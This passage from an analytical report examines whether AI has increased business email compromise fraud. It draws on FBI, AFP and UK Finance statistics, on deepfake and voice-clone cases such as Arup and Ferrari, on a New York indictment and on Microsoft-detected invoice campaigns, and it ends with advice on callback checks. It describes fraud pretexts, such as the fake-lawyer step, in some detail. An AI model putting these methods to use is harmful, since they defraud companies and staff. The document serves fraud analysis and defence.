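Such an experiment would have to be large, because completed changes would probably be rare. If 2 percent of the human-written requests succeeded and 4 percent of the AI-written ones, researchers would need about 1,140 employees in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 0.5 and 1 percent, they would need about 4,700 in each group. Bethany's university had more than 9,000 employees but only 202 in finance jobs, so the larger experiment would require dozens of organizations of that size.

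## What the loss figures show

The experiments measured clicks, but complaints, surveys and bank records can give some idea of how much money companies lose. In the United States, reported losses from BEC grew more slowly after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If language models had greatly increased BEC, we would expect those losses to have grown faster.

### US losses before and after ChatGPT

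The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, has BEC figures for the last three years. The FBI's *2022 Internet Crime Report* and an earlier edition extend the series back to 2018. The last column of the table shows losses divided by complaints.

| Year | BEC losses | Complaints | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1.298 billion | 20,373 | $63,700 |
| 2019 | $1.777 billion | 23,775 | $74,700 |
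| 2020 | $1.867 billion | 19,369 | $96,400 |
| 2021 | $2.396 billion | 19,954 | $120,100 |
| 2022 | $2.742 billion | 21,832 | $125,600 |
| 2023 | $2.947 billion | 21,489 | $137,100 |
| 2024 | $2.770 billion | 21,442 | $129,200 |
| 2025 | $3.047 billion | 24,768 | $123,000 |

Losses more than doubled between 2018 and 2022, growing by about 21 percent a year. Over the next three years they grew by 11 percent in total, or less than 4 percent a year, and inflation accounts for part of that. The number of complaints in 2025 was the highest in the series, but only 4 percent higher than in 2019.

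BEC losses have also grown more slowly than losses from other internet crime. They rose 10 percent in 2025, while all losses reported to the FBI rose 26 percent, to $20.9 billion. Losses from investment fraud rose 32 percent, and losses to criminals posing as government officials nearly doubled. BEC made up about 44 percent of all reported losses in 2020 but 15 percent in 2025. If AI is partly responsible for the general rise in fraud, it seems to have helped investment scammers more than BEC scammers.

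These trends don't prove that AI adds little to BEC, because companies and banks may have improved their defenses at the same time, and losses might have fallen without AI. We also can't estimate AI's effect by extending the earlier trend. If losses had kept growing at 21 percent a year, they would have reached $4.8 billion in 2025, about $1.8 billion more than the FBI recorded, but we have no reason to think that language models prevented the difference.

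One part of the series does fit the argument that making messages easier to tailor makes smaller thefts worthwhile, which would lead to more complaints and a lower average loss. Between 2023 and 2025, complaints rose 15 percent and the average loss fell 10 percent. But victims may have become more willing to report, since complaints to the FBI about internet crime of every kind rose about 17 percent in 2025 alone.

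A complaint also doesn't always involve a loss. SecurityWeek's *FBI: Cybercrime Losses Surpassed $16.6 Billion in 2024* reports that only 256,000 of that year's roughly 860,000 complaints disclosed one. If more companies reported failed BEC attempts, the average loss per complaint would fall even if successful thefts were as large as before.

The BEC total also includes losses by individuals, because the FBI's definition covers people who regularly make wire transfers or work with suppliers. One of its examples is an elderly home buyer in Missouri who received forged instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. By 2022 the definition also covered hijacked phone numbers and virtual meetings, which the 2020 version didn't mention. These changes could have raised the later figures somewhat, which makes the slower growth after 2022 more striking. But nobody knows how many companies don't report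 their losses, or whether that share has changed.

### The complaints that mention AI

The 2025 report also counts complaints that mention AI. The FBI tagged 135 of the 24,768 BEC complaints (0.5 percent) as "AI related". These complaints reported losses of $30.3 million, or 1 percent of BEC losses. These losses are less than a quarter of the $129 million alleged in a single indictment, although that scheme ran for several years and had victims around the world.

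The tag means only that the information in the complaint contains a reference to AI. A victim who merely suspects that a chatbot wrote the email can therefore add to the count, while a victim who never considers the possibility does not. The share of complaints with the tag varies a lot between types of fraud:

| Type of fraud | Complaints | AI-tagged complaints | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
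|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Employment | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Romance and other false relationships | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Technical support | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| BEC | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

BEC has the lowest share of tagged complaints in the table. BEC gangs may use AI less than other fraudsters do, or their victims may be less likely to notice it. The FBI describes investment scams that use AI-generated videos of celebrities and chief executives, and a victim may later learn that the celebrity never made the video. An email about a supplier's new bank account looks much the same whether a person or a language model wrote it.

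The average loss in an AI-tagged BEC complaint was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for BEC overall. This difference may arise because conspicuous cases are more likely to be tagged, rather than because AI makes each theft larger. A company that has lost a great deal is more likely to investigate how it happened, and someone who has spoken to a fake executive on a video call has an obvious reason to mention AI. With only 135 tagged complaints, a single loss of about $14 million could also explain the whole difference, and the published totals don't show whether there was one.

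The breakdown by type of fraud is also incomplete. The FBI tagged 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million, but the types it lists add up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million. Some of the remaining complaints could involve BEC. Even if BEC accounted for all of the missing $95 million, AI-tagged cases would still make up only about 4 percent of BEC losses.

People have read more into these numbers than the definition allows. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026), an article on a cybersecurity trade site, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". It also describes the BEC cases as having a "confirmed AI component", though the FBI did not claim to have confirmed it. The true figure is probably higher, since a victim can easily overlook AI in an email, but the $893 million is a minimum only if the mentions of AI are correct.

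The FBI draws a similar unsupported conclusion from the gap between the $632 million in AI-tagged investment losses and the total of more than $8 billion. It says the gap demonstrates that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. Some surely don't, but the gap would also exist if most of those scams had not used AI.

SecureWorld reports that this was the first edition with a section on AI, so there is no earlier figure to compare with. The count may well rise next year, but greater public awareness could cause a rise even if criminals' use of AI stayed the same.

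### How much the tag could miss

The uncertainty is easier to see with a formula. Let T be the number of tagged complaints, q the share of them that really involved AI, and d the share of real AI cases that receive the tag. Then

number of AI cases = T × q / d

For BEC, T is 135. Suppose every mention of AI is correct (q = 1), but the tag misses nine real cases in ten (d = 0.1). There would then be 1,350 AI cases, or 5.5 percent of BEC complaints. They would account for about 6 percent of BEC losses if the average loss in the missed cases matched that in other untagged BEC cases, and about 10 percent if it matched that in the tagged ones.

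The next table shows other values of d, with q still at 1 and the missed cases assumed to be of ordinary size.

| Real AI cases that receive the tag | Number of AI cases | Share of BEC complaints | Share of BEC losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| One in 2 | 270 | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| One in 10 | 1,350 | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| One in 50 | 6,750 | 27% | 28% |
| One in 100 | 13,500 | 55% | 55% |

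If only one in 183 cases involving AI received the tag, AI would have played a part in every BEC complaint of 2025. That is less far-fetched than it sounds, because a criminal who uses a chatbot to tidy up an email leaves the victim no sign of AI to report. Some complaints may also mention AI mistakenly. If half of the tagged complaints did, every number of AI cases in the table would fall by half.

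The FBI's figures are therefore consistent with almost any estimate of how common AI is in BEC. The tag is more useful as a count of cases in which the victim noticed signs of AI. That may be a fair share of all cases involving cloned voices and deepfake video, but the tag is close to useless for written messages.

### Why a true count would not measure uplift

Knowing which frauds involved AI would not be enough to show how much AI added to losses, because the same criminals might have stolen some of the money without it. Suppose investigators could establish that criminals used AI to steal about $1.5 billion in 2025, half of all BEC losses that year. If they would have stolen 90 percent of that money using templates or their own writing, AI added about $150 million. If they would have stolen only 40 percent, it added about $900 million.

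Some of AI's benefit to criminals might not show up in the loss figures. A gang that uses AI to steal the same amount with a tenth of the work gains a great deal, but its victims lose no more than before. Much of the benefit that Heiding and colleagues estimated was of this kind. The gang could use the time it saves to attack more companies, which would raise losses, but the shortage of money mules could prevent that.

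To estimate AI's effect on losses, researchers would need to compare similar companies whose exposure to AI-assisted criminals differed for some unrelated reason. That is difficult when criminals everywhere can use the same models. Insurers can at least calculate how often the companies they cover lose money to fraud, because they examine each loss before paying and know how many companies they insure. The FBI can't do this from voluntary complaints. But insurance claims leave out uninsured companies and, like complaints, don't show what would have happened without AI.

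### Surveys that mix attempts with losses

Surveys of companies are more alarming. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a US organization for people who manage companies' cash and payments, reports that BEC affected 74 percent of organizations in 2025 (AFP 2026). For 2024, it reported that 63 percent had cited BEC as an avenue for fraud attempts. This 11-point increase in one year looks like strong evidence that the threat is growing.

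However, "affected" includes attempts. A company whose clerk deleted one forged email counts the same as one that received a hundred such emails or lost $5 million. AFP's announcement is headlined *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026), but its 76 percent figure covers "attempted or actual" fraud. If AI lets criminals write to more companies, a survey like this should show it quickly, whether or not anyone pays.

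The 74 percent figure for BEC also probably covers only organizations that experienced payments fraud, not all respondents. The key findings refer simply to "organizations", but the chart with nearly the same figure is limited to those that experienced such fraud. Since 76 percent of respondents did, about 56 percent of all respondents would have encountered BEC. If the figure were 74 percent of all respondents, almost every organization that had experienced any fraud, including forged checks, would also have encountered BEC, which is less plausible. AFP's table on the sources of fraud puts BEC and other fraudulent email at 70 percent of affected organizations.

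Older results make the increase look less dramatic. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, *AFP Survey Finds Business Email Compromise Cases Down, But Caution Urged* (Kahn, 2022) reported that criminals had targeted 68 percent of organizations with BEC in 2021, eight points fewer than in 2020. The 2020 figure was therefore 76 percent, slightly above the one for 2025. AFP credited the fall in 2021 to better training and procedures. The share has since fallen and risen again, with no obvious break when language models became widely available.

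In the AFP survey, 7 percent of organizations that had experienced payments fraud reported a deepfake attempt, such as a cloned voice or altered video. That is much higher than the 0.5 percent of BEC complaints with the FBI's tag, but AFP counted organizations that noticed at least one attempt, while the FBI counted individual complaints. The survey had 465 respondents, and 7 percent of those whose organizations had experienced fraud is only about 25 people. AFP says deepfakes have not yet had a widespread direct effect on payment systems.

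AFP does separate out losses for payments fraud in general. Among affected organizations, 48 percent of those with less than $1 billion in annual revenue lost money, compared with 66 percent of the larger ones. These figures include losses from stolen and altered checks, and checks remain the most common target, so the figures are a poor measure of BEC losses.

The sample is not random, since AFP sent the questionnaire to its members and prospective members. Truist, a bank that sells fraud protection to companies, sponsored the survey. AFP says it alone was responsible for the questions and conclusions, and the figures on attempts are not unusually high compared with its earlier surveys. Even so, these figures are best treated as a rough guide to how often finance staff notice BEC rather than a measure of how much it costs.

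### Falling losses in Britain

British banks have better data on completed fraud. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* uses records from the trade body's members, mainly banks and card companies, and counts only cases in which someone lost money. It separates invoice redirection, which it calls invoice and mandate fraud, from executive impersonation, which it calls CEO fraud. Losses from invoice and mandate fraud, including those of private customers, fell from £68.8 million in 2020 to £41.3 million in 2025. The table covers only accounts held by businesses and other organizations.

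| Year | Invoice redirection | Executive impersonation | Cases of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £43.6 million | £3.9 million | 2,093 |
| 2021 | £36.8 million | £11.6 million | 2,171 |
| 2022 | £34.5 million | £12.9 million | 1,851 |
| 2023 | £35.0 million | £11.2 million | 2,007 |
| 2024 | £32.3 million | £11.1 million | 1,548 |
| 2025 | £28.0 million | £4.8 million | 1,388 |

Between 2022 and 2025, combined losses on these accounts fell 31 percent and the number of cases fell 25 percent. These declines are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has already caused a surge in successful BEC everywhere. The sharp drop in executive impersonation losses in 2025 deserves less weight than the longer decline in invoice redirection, because there were only 171 executive impersonation cases on business accounts that year and a few large thefts could reverse the drop.

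Victims also authorize the payment themselves in investment, purchase, romance and advance-fee scams, but losses from these all rose to record levels. Total losses from authorized payments rose 19 percent to £576.4 million. In the FBI's figures, investment fraud also grew much faster than BEC. A criminal who redirects a genuine payment has to get past any checks the bank and the payer make on the new account. In an investment scam, the victim intends to pay the account the criminal gives them, so UK Finance thinks warnings and checks on the recipient's name are less effective.

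UK Finance credits the fall in invoice redirection to the industry's spending on prevention and to customer education. As a trade body for banks, it has an interest in that explanation, and it also argues that technology and telecom companies should contribute more to the cost of fraud. But the same report includes record losses from other scams, and both the number of invoice redirection cases and the amount lost fell.

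The British figures don't show whether criminals tried less often, because UK Finance leaves out failed attempts. Staff of BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection, report in a foreword that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose 62 percent during 2025. They also say that criminals use AI to personalize and automate attacks, but they don't show that AI caused the rise. The 62 percent figure covers scams of every kind. If BEC attempts also rose, British companies and banks must have stopped a larger share of them.

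UK Finance also publishes where victims say a fraud began. Email accounted for 12 percent of losses from authorized payments in 2022 and 7 percent in 2025. This fits the fall in invoice redirection. But the share of losses with no known origin rose from 4 to 24 percent over the same period, so some of the decline in email's share may be due to missing information.

Irish figures are less useful here, although they have risen, as we would expect if AI were adding to fraud. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports a sharp increase in the value of fraudulent payments but only a marginal one in their number. The total covers all kinds of payment fraud, so it doesn't show whether invoice redirection rose or fell. And if AI's main effect were to make small thefts worthwhile, we wouldn't expect the average fraudulent payment to get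 larger.

The comparison between Britain and the United States is more informative. Criminals can use the same language models against companies in either country, yet from 2022 to 2025 British losses fell by nearly a third while American losses rose by a tenth. Differences in measurement could explain some of this. The FBI's BEC total is roughly fifty times the British one, a far larger gap than the one between the two economies, so the totals probably don't cover the same range of cases. But if the trends are even roughly right, AI can't be the only thing that determines how much companies lose. The way companies and banks handle a change of account is an obvious factor to examine.

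## What AI contributed in known cases

Police statements, court papers and company reports sometimes show what AI did in a particular theft, which national totals can't. Four questions help in reading them: which routine the criminals imitated, what AI demonstrably did, which check was missing or failed, and whether the fraud could have worked without AI. The answer to the last question is always a judgment, because nobody can repeat the theft without AI.

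### Arup's video meeting

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message in the name of the chief financial officer in London. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* describes it as an invitation to an encrypted video meeting with four to six colleagues. The employee had doubts, but China Daily (2024) reports that they faded once the supposed chief financial officer and several supposed colleagues appeared on screen. Police later concluded that the employee was the only real person on the call.

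The employee then made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, police told Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2024). The transfers totaled HK$200 million (about $25.6 million), an average of around $1.7 million each. Days later the employee contacted head office and learned that the orders were false.

This was executive impersonation with a meeting added to the usual message. A subsidiary's finance staff sometimes move large sums on instructions from headquarters, and they may know the people giving them mainly from video calls.

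Baron Chan, a senior Hong Kong police officer, said the fraudsters in this case had taken video and audio of the executives from YouTube and used deepfake technology to imitate their voices. Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) adds that, according to Chan, the videos were recorded in advance and involved no dialogue with the victim. People nevertheless often cite the case as proof that criminals can fake a live conversation with a roomful of executives. The fake finance chief spent most of the meeting giving instructions and ended it in a hurry. The Hong Kong government later said the fraudster left on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message.

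According to that account, AI produced a recording good enough to reassure a doubtful employee, and the recording did not have to answer any questions. There is no sign that a language model was used, since a person could easily have typed the messages before and after the meeting.

Several facts about the call were never established. The government said only that police "believed" a recording had been used, and the early accounts don't fully agree. Police told RTHK that the fakes were based on real past online conferences. If those were public webinars, this fits the YouTube explanation. If they were internal meetings, the criminals had obtained recordings from inside the company. That would be hard to reconcile with Arup's statement, quoted in Construction Briefing's *Arup employee falls victim to US$25 million deepfake video call scam*, that none of its internal systems were compromised.

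It is also unclear how much of the video imagery AI generated. Chan spoke mainly of voices, while another China Daily (2024) report describes real people's faces placed onto fraudulent footage. In *'Everyone looked real'*, an early South China Morning Post report, Kong mentions more than one employee and more than one video call, while later statements describe one employee and one meeting. Police had made no arrests when they announced the case. When Arup confirmed months later that it was the victim, it told the design magazine Dezeen that it couldn't give details while the investigation was open.

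The most obvious missing check was a call to head office before the first transfer. It would probably have prevented the entire loss, since the employee's later call exposed the fraud immediately. In its account, the government says that the employee authorized the transfers, but not whether anyone else at Arup had to approve 15 large payments within about a week. Knowing this would help other companies more than any detail of the video.

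Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, called the incident "technology-enhanced social engineering" rather than a cyberattack, according to the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*. Criminals had been impersonating executives for years without such technology, and Rimasauskas took far more than $25 million with emails and forged paperwork. But the Arup employee distrusted the message until the video changed their mind. Without the video, the attempt would probably have failed, which makes Arup the clearest published example of uplift from AI. The evidence isn't conclusive, because it relies on what the deceived employee remembered afterwards.

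### One question at Ferrari

A criminal who only plays a recording can't answer the victim's questions. In July 2024, someone instead tried a live call on an executive at Ferrari. Bloomberg reported that the executive had received WhatsApp messages from an unfamiliar number, in the name of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, about a secret acquisition and a nondisclosure agreement. A caller then imitated Vigna's voice, including his southern Italian accent, and brought up a confidential financial transaction.

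The executive noticed that the caller sounded slightly mechanical. When the executive asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

The fraudster had cloned Vigna's voice but lacked the two men's knowledge of each other. Like any check that depends on suspicion, though, the question could help only if something seemed wrong. The executive asked it because the number was strange and the voice sounded a little off, and better cloning would remove the second warning. A criminal reading Vigna's mail might even have known the book. The attempt shows that a live voice clone could fail against an alert listener in 2024, but it gives little idea of how often others succeeded.

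In March 2025, according to the Singapore police, the finance director of a multinational company's Singapore operation received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer and joined a Zoom meeting with what looked like the chief executive and other senior staff. The director transferred about $499,000. When the criminals asked for another $1.4 million, the director became suspicious and raised the alarm, and police in Singapore and Hong Kong held the transferred money.

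The victim was a senior finance professional, and the case came more than a year after Arup's loss made headlines around the world. Seniority may have helped the criminals, because a finance director can often order a payment that a clerk would have to refer to a superior. The fake executives seem to have been convincing enough to get half a million dollars, but the fraud ended when the criminals asked for a further sum nearly three times as large. As in the Arup case, the police account establishes that the faces were fake but does not make clear how much the criminals could respond to what the victim said.

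### A secret deal and a lawyer

American prosecutors have since alleged a much larger fraud that used the same pretext as the messages at Ferrari. On November 5, 2026, they unsealed an indictment in New York accusing Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of taking about $129 million from companies around the world. Police arrested the men in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September, and extradition requests were still pending when the U.S. Department of Justice published *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026).

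The scheme allegedly ran from July 2024 to February 2026 and usually began in the accounting department. An employee received an email, supposedly from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential transaction. A phone or video call followed, in which someone imitated the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The supposed chief executive told the employee to contact a lawyer at a large international firm who was working on the same deal. The lawyer, also an impostor, told the employee where to wire the money. Edelson (2026), in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, adds that the group sometimes sent messages through electronic signature services such as DocuSign before the calls.

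The sequence imitates a real company acquisition, which can involve outside lawyers, nondisclosure agreements and a large payment to an account the buyer has never used. Every feature that should worry a payables clerk therefore has an innocent explanation. The demand for secrecy also gives the employee a reason not to ask a colleague. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Soall kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call" that was meant to stop victims from discussing the matter with fellow employees.

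An employee who wants confirmation before sending millions of dollars can also speak to the lawyer, who knows about the deal and agrees with the chief executive. This feels like verification, but unlike a callback, it doesn't check the request independently, because the employee found the lawyer through the request itself, and the lawyer and the supposed chief executive belong to the same gang.

None of this requires AI, and IC3 was already warning about fake lawyers in 2016. Prosecutors allege that the group used AI in the calls to sound like executives and attorneys, and sometimes to look like them. The Justice Department didn't name a product or explain how the imitation worked in its announcement. Instead of "AI", it used the term "super intelligence", which usually refers to a system far more capable than any person.

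Voice cloning would have been most useful for imitating the chief executive, whose voice an employee might know. It would have added little to imitating the lawyer if the employee had never spoken to the real one. The handwritten script suggests that a person did much of the talking, although a program could have altered that person's voice in real time.

The $129 million also needs some context. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists losses at six of the victims:

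| Victim | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

These six losses total $31.9 million, a quarter of the overall amount, and average $5.3 million. If the other victims lost similar amounts, about 24 companies paid. Yet the indictment describes thousands of targets, according to an Associated Press story in ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). If there were 2,000 targets, roughly 1.2 percent would have paid. The number of victims could be higher if the six losses are unusually large, and many targets may have ignored the first email and never heard the cloned voice. Even so, the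 alleged scheme seems to have failed at nearly every company targeted.

Edelson describes one of the failed frauds. In October 2024 an employee at a large New York investment firm agreed to help with a secret deal, spoke to the lawyer and authorized a transfer of $2.85 million. The firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment. We don't know what the department noticed, but the firm kept its money even though the employee was completely deceived. This is good evidence that a company's procedures decide the outcome, at least where someone outside the conversation has the power to refuse the transfer.

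The allegations also bear on the argument about money mules. Prosecutors say Hazan mainly laundered the proceeds, and boasted of laundering more than $400 million in the previous three years. That figure deserves little trust, but if it was even partly true, the group could move far more money than it stole in this case. Skeptics can rightly point out that the scheme needed a specialist in laundering. But for a gang that has one, a shortage of mules would not prevent AI from increasing the amount stolen.

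The scheme could probably have worked at some companies without cloned voices, since the pretext is old and a good mimic would be worth hiring for $5 million. But human mimics would probably have struggled to imitate the chief executives of many companies. AI may therefore have widened the range of targets more than it improved the chances at any one of them. A trial could produce evidence on this that the public charges don't contain.

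### A million emails in August

The cases above involve voices and faces, but written fraud is more common. The best recent account of it comes from Microsoft, which detected more than a million fraudulent emails between August 3 and 5, 2026. Almost 88 percent went to users in the United States.

The emails told accounts payable staff to pay an invoice of nearly $50,000 by bank transfer. Each email began with a short approval in the name of the targeted company's chief executive or another senior officer. A detailed invoice followed for an annual subscription to ServiceNow, a real workplace software company that had no part in the fraud. Below the invoice, an invented email conversation showed the executive and ServiceNow's president discussing the purchase.

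The package combines executive impersonation with a forged supplier invoice. The payables clerk sees a decision that others have apparently already made, so paying looks like the last step in a routine. The story is plausible at many companies because large firms do buy such subscriptions and nobody in a warehouse has to confirm delivery.

Microsoft found signs of AI in the code that controlled the emails' appearance: long explanatory comments, neatly labeled sections, a very uniform construction, long dashes and banners made of equals signs. It warns that these signs don't establish how much of the content AI generated. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) repeats that caution, although it opens by presenting the campaign as an example of criminals' increasing use of AI.

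The caution is justified because careful programmers also write comments and label sections, and commercial email templates are full of both. At most, the signs suggest that somebody used a model to build the template. The senders did little tailoring. They inserted the names of the recipient company and an executive but left the invoice numbers and the story largely the same. Mail-merge software has been able to make such substitutions for decades.

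In the earlier profit formula, AI may have reduced F, the fixed cost of preparing the campaign, without changing c, the cost of each message. Saving a day or two of design work makes almost no difference when the campaign sends a million messages. The larger benefit would be in quality, if AI lets criminals produce professional-looking invoices they couldn't have made before.

The quality of the emails was uneven. The "forwarded" emails lacked the headers of real ones and weren't indented as earlier messages normally are. The display names didn't match the sending addresses. One subject line reads "ACH Parment" (ACH is the American system for transfers between bank accounts), if Microsoft has copied it correctly. The story also contradicted itself, because the executive asked ServiceNow to send the invoice directly to the payables staff without copying the executive, but it arrived from the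 executive's address.

A close reader could have caught most of these faults, but a payables office had better checks. The subscription would have had no purchase order. A ServiceNow customer would have had a different bank account in its supplier record, and any other company would have had no record. The fraud could succeed only where an executive's approval was enough to bypass those checks.

Microsoft reports no losses, but some companies may have paid, because an email provider can see messages but not the bank transfers that may follow them. If one email in 100,000 had worked, ten companies would have lost a total of about half a million dollars, and Microsoft might not have known. We therefore know how many emails Microsoft detected, but not how well they worked.

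### The same scale without a language model

Two months earlier, on June 1, another automated campaign reached more than 67,000 users at over 42,000 organizations in two hours and 44 minutes, or about 400 users a minute. Microsoft traces it to a Python script and a commercial bulk email service, and doesn't mention a language model.

The script inserted the names of executives and sent the emails to general mailboxes such as "payroll" and "accountsreceivable", so the criminals didn't need to know who worked there. It also recorded who had opened the email, so they knew whom to pursue. A chatbot may have helped to write the text or the script, but the criminals could have done everything Microsoft describes without one.

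Some of the messages were ordinary attempts at payroll diversion in the name of the chief executive or president. The others asked for no money. Someone posing as a sales executive requested the latest aging report, which lists the customers who owe a company money and how long each debt has been outstanding, along with the customers' contact details. A callback rule for bank changes or a second approver for payments would not apply to such a request. But a criminal could use the report to see which customers to approach with false bank details for the company, and how much each owed.

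Aging reports weaken one part of the case that AI contributes much to this kind of fraud. Heiding and colleagues showed that a model can research a target for a few cents, but a criminal can learn things from a single aging report that no search of public pages would reveal. Emailing an employee at the supplier to ask for the report may be the cheapest way to research a target.

Set side by side, the June and August campaigns used much the same method, with one template, automatic substitutions and bulk delivery. August's emails were more elaborate, and AI may be the reason. The scale came from automation that criminals already had. (A few such campaigns can also distort the statistics. Microsoft counted 3.9 million BEC attacks in the whole of June, so the million emails in August amounted to a quarter of a month's normal traffic in three days.)

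### Why these are the cases we know

These examples are not a random sample, because news outlets report deepfake meetings but usually not clerks who pay forged invoices without calling the supplier. In mid-2024 the Hong Kong authorities knew of only three deepfake video scams since the start of 2023, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*. One was the Arup case, and another cost a multinational trading company HK$4 million in May 2024, after a video conference of almost half an hour.

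The Hong Kong government's *Stepping up efforts to combat fraud* cites 20,760 deception cases in the first half of 2025, 4.3 percent more than a year earlier, which implies about 19,900 in the first half of 2024. Even if all three deepfake cases had occurred in the first half of 2024, they would have been about one in 6,600 deception cases. Most deception cases are not BEC, and police may have missed some deepfakes, but the comparison gives an idea of how unrepresentative a famous case can be.

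A simple calculation shows how much publicity can distort the picture. Let a be the share of all BEC cases in which victims notice AI, and let g be how many times more likely such a case is to become widely known than any other. Then

share of AI cases among known cases = a·g / (a·g + 1 − a)

The FBI's tag suggests that *a* is about 0.5 percent. If a case with visible AI were 100 times more likely to become widely known than one without (an invented but not absurd figure), AI would appear in about a third of widely known cases.

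Other large frauds did not involve a deepfake. In August 2025 three men were extradited from Ghana to the United States to face charges in the same New York district over thefts of more than $100 million. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ghanaian Nationals Extradited for Roles in $100M Romance and Wire Fraud Ring* describes their methods as romance scams and BEC. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Transnational Email Fraud Scheme Nets Prison Terms for Four Defendants* covers a BEC scheme that took more than $38 million and had begun by August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Both cases involved more money than the Arup video call, but neither became as famous an example of business fraud.

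The people who report incidents have their own reasons to stress technology. A company looks less careless if it lost money to a remarkable deepfake than if nobody phoned head office to check the request. Security firms sell protection against new threats, and prosecutors want the public to take their warnings seriously. Even if they are all honest, these incentives can lead published accounts to emphasize AI over a missing callback.

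Victims rarely notice when a language model wrote a message, so published cases probably understate the use of models for writing and exaggerate the importance of deepfakes. None of the cases here documents a language model answering a clerk's questions until the clerk changed a supplier's account. That could mean it rarely happens, or that nobody could tell when it did.

All of the incidents with cloned voices or faces were executive impersonation. Invoice redirection cost businesses in Britain almost six times as much as executive impersonation in 2025, yet no well-known AI case is a clear example of it. A fraudster who forges a change of bank details needs no cloned face or voice unless somebody calls to check.

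Failed attempts are even harder to find. The one against Ferrari became public because it made a good story, and the one against the New York investment firm because prosecutors included it in an indictment. An employee who calls the supplier, learns that the request is false and deletes it leaves no public record. The known cases can therefore show how a fraud worked and sometimes what AI did in it, but not how often the same approach succeeds.

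| Case | Routine imitated | What AI did | Check missing or passed | Could it have worked without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, 2024 | Payment order from head office | Produced a one-way video of executives, according to police | No callback before paying; second approval unknown | Probably not with this employee |
| Ferrari, 2024 | Confidential acquisition | Imitated the chief executive's voice, according to press reports | A personal question stopped it | Unknown; it failed even with AI |
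| Singapore, 2025 | Payment order from senior executives | Imitated executives on video, according to police | No callback before the first payment | Possibly, but the video seems to have mattered |
| New York indictment, 2024–2026 (alleged) | Secret deal with outside lawyers | Imitated voices and sometimes faces | False lawyer took the place of a callback; operations staff stopped one payment | Probably at some companies |
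| Microsoft, August 2026 | Payment of an approved invoice | May have helped build the template | Unknown; no losses reported | Yes |
| Microsoft, June 2026 | Request for a customer report or payroll change | Nothing established | Unknown; no losses reported | Yes, and it may have run without any |

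## Whether internal checks hold when voices and faces can be forged

The Arup employee discovered the fraud by contacting head office, but only after sending $25 million. A company can require that contact before any payment, so that it happens even when nobody is suspicious. AI can undermine a check that depends on recognizing a person, but it has much less effect on one that requires something a criminal can't get by imitation, such as control of somebody else's phone.

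### Calling a number already on file

To verify a change of bank details by callback, an employee calls the person who normally handles payments at the supplier, using the phone number in the existing supplier record or the contract rather than any number in the request. The employee asks whether the supplier has changed banks. Ideally the contact reads out the new account number, because someone in a hurry may say yes to whatever a caller reads to them. Before anyone enters the new account, the employee notes whom they spoke to, when, and on which number.

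Voice cloning does little against this procedure. A criminal can phone the clerk using a perfect copy of the voice of the supplier's finance manager, and may also make the supplier's number appear on the clerk's screen. But when the clerk hangs up and dials the number on file, the call goes to the supplier. The clerk doesn't have to recognize anyone's voice, which matters because many clerks have never met the people they call.

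An employee can also check an executive's request by calling the number in the company directory. The trade publication CFO Dive describes a case from Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), which analyzes claims on the company's cyber insurance policies. The chief financial officer of a financial services company joined a Microsoft Teams call with what seemed to be the chief executive and an outside lawyer to discuss an urgent acquisition. Criminals had cloned both voices from public recordings, and the chief financial officer authorized the transfer.

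Resilience got the money back through the bank and believes a call to the chief executive on a known number could have prevented the fraud. That seems right, since nothing suggests the criminals controlled the chief executive's phone as well as the meeting.

### When the call fails

The simplest mistake when verifying a request is to call the number it gives. In one incident from the AFP survey, someone posing as a client emailed new bank details, and accounts payable staff called the number in the email to confirm them. Only two accidents kept the company from losing money. Its system failed to update the details correctly, so the payment went to the real client. When the fraudster demanded payment again, the company sent a wire transfer, which was returned because the fraudulent account couldn't accept wires.

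A callback also fails if the criminal has already changed the number on file. CBS News' *Baltimore lost $800,000 in vendor payment fraud scheme, inspector general finds* reports that the fraudster began by submitting a fake supplier contact form in December 2024, about two months before the city changed the bank account. If that form included a phone number, a clerk who called the number on file in February would have reached the criminal. A company therefore has to treat a new phone number or contact person as seriously as a new bank account, and confirm it with the old contact.

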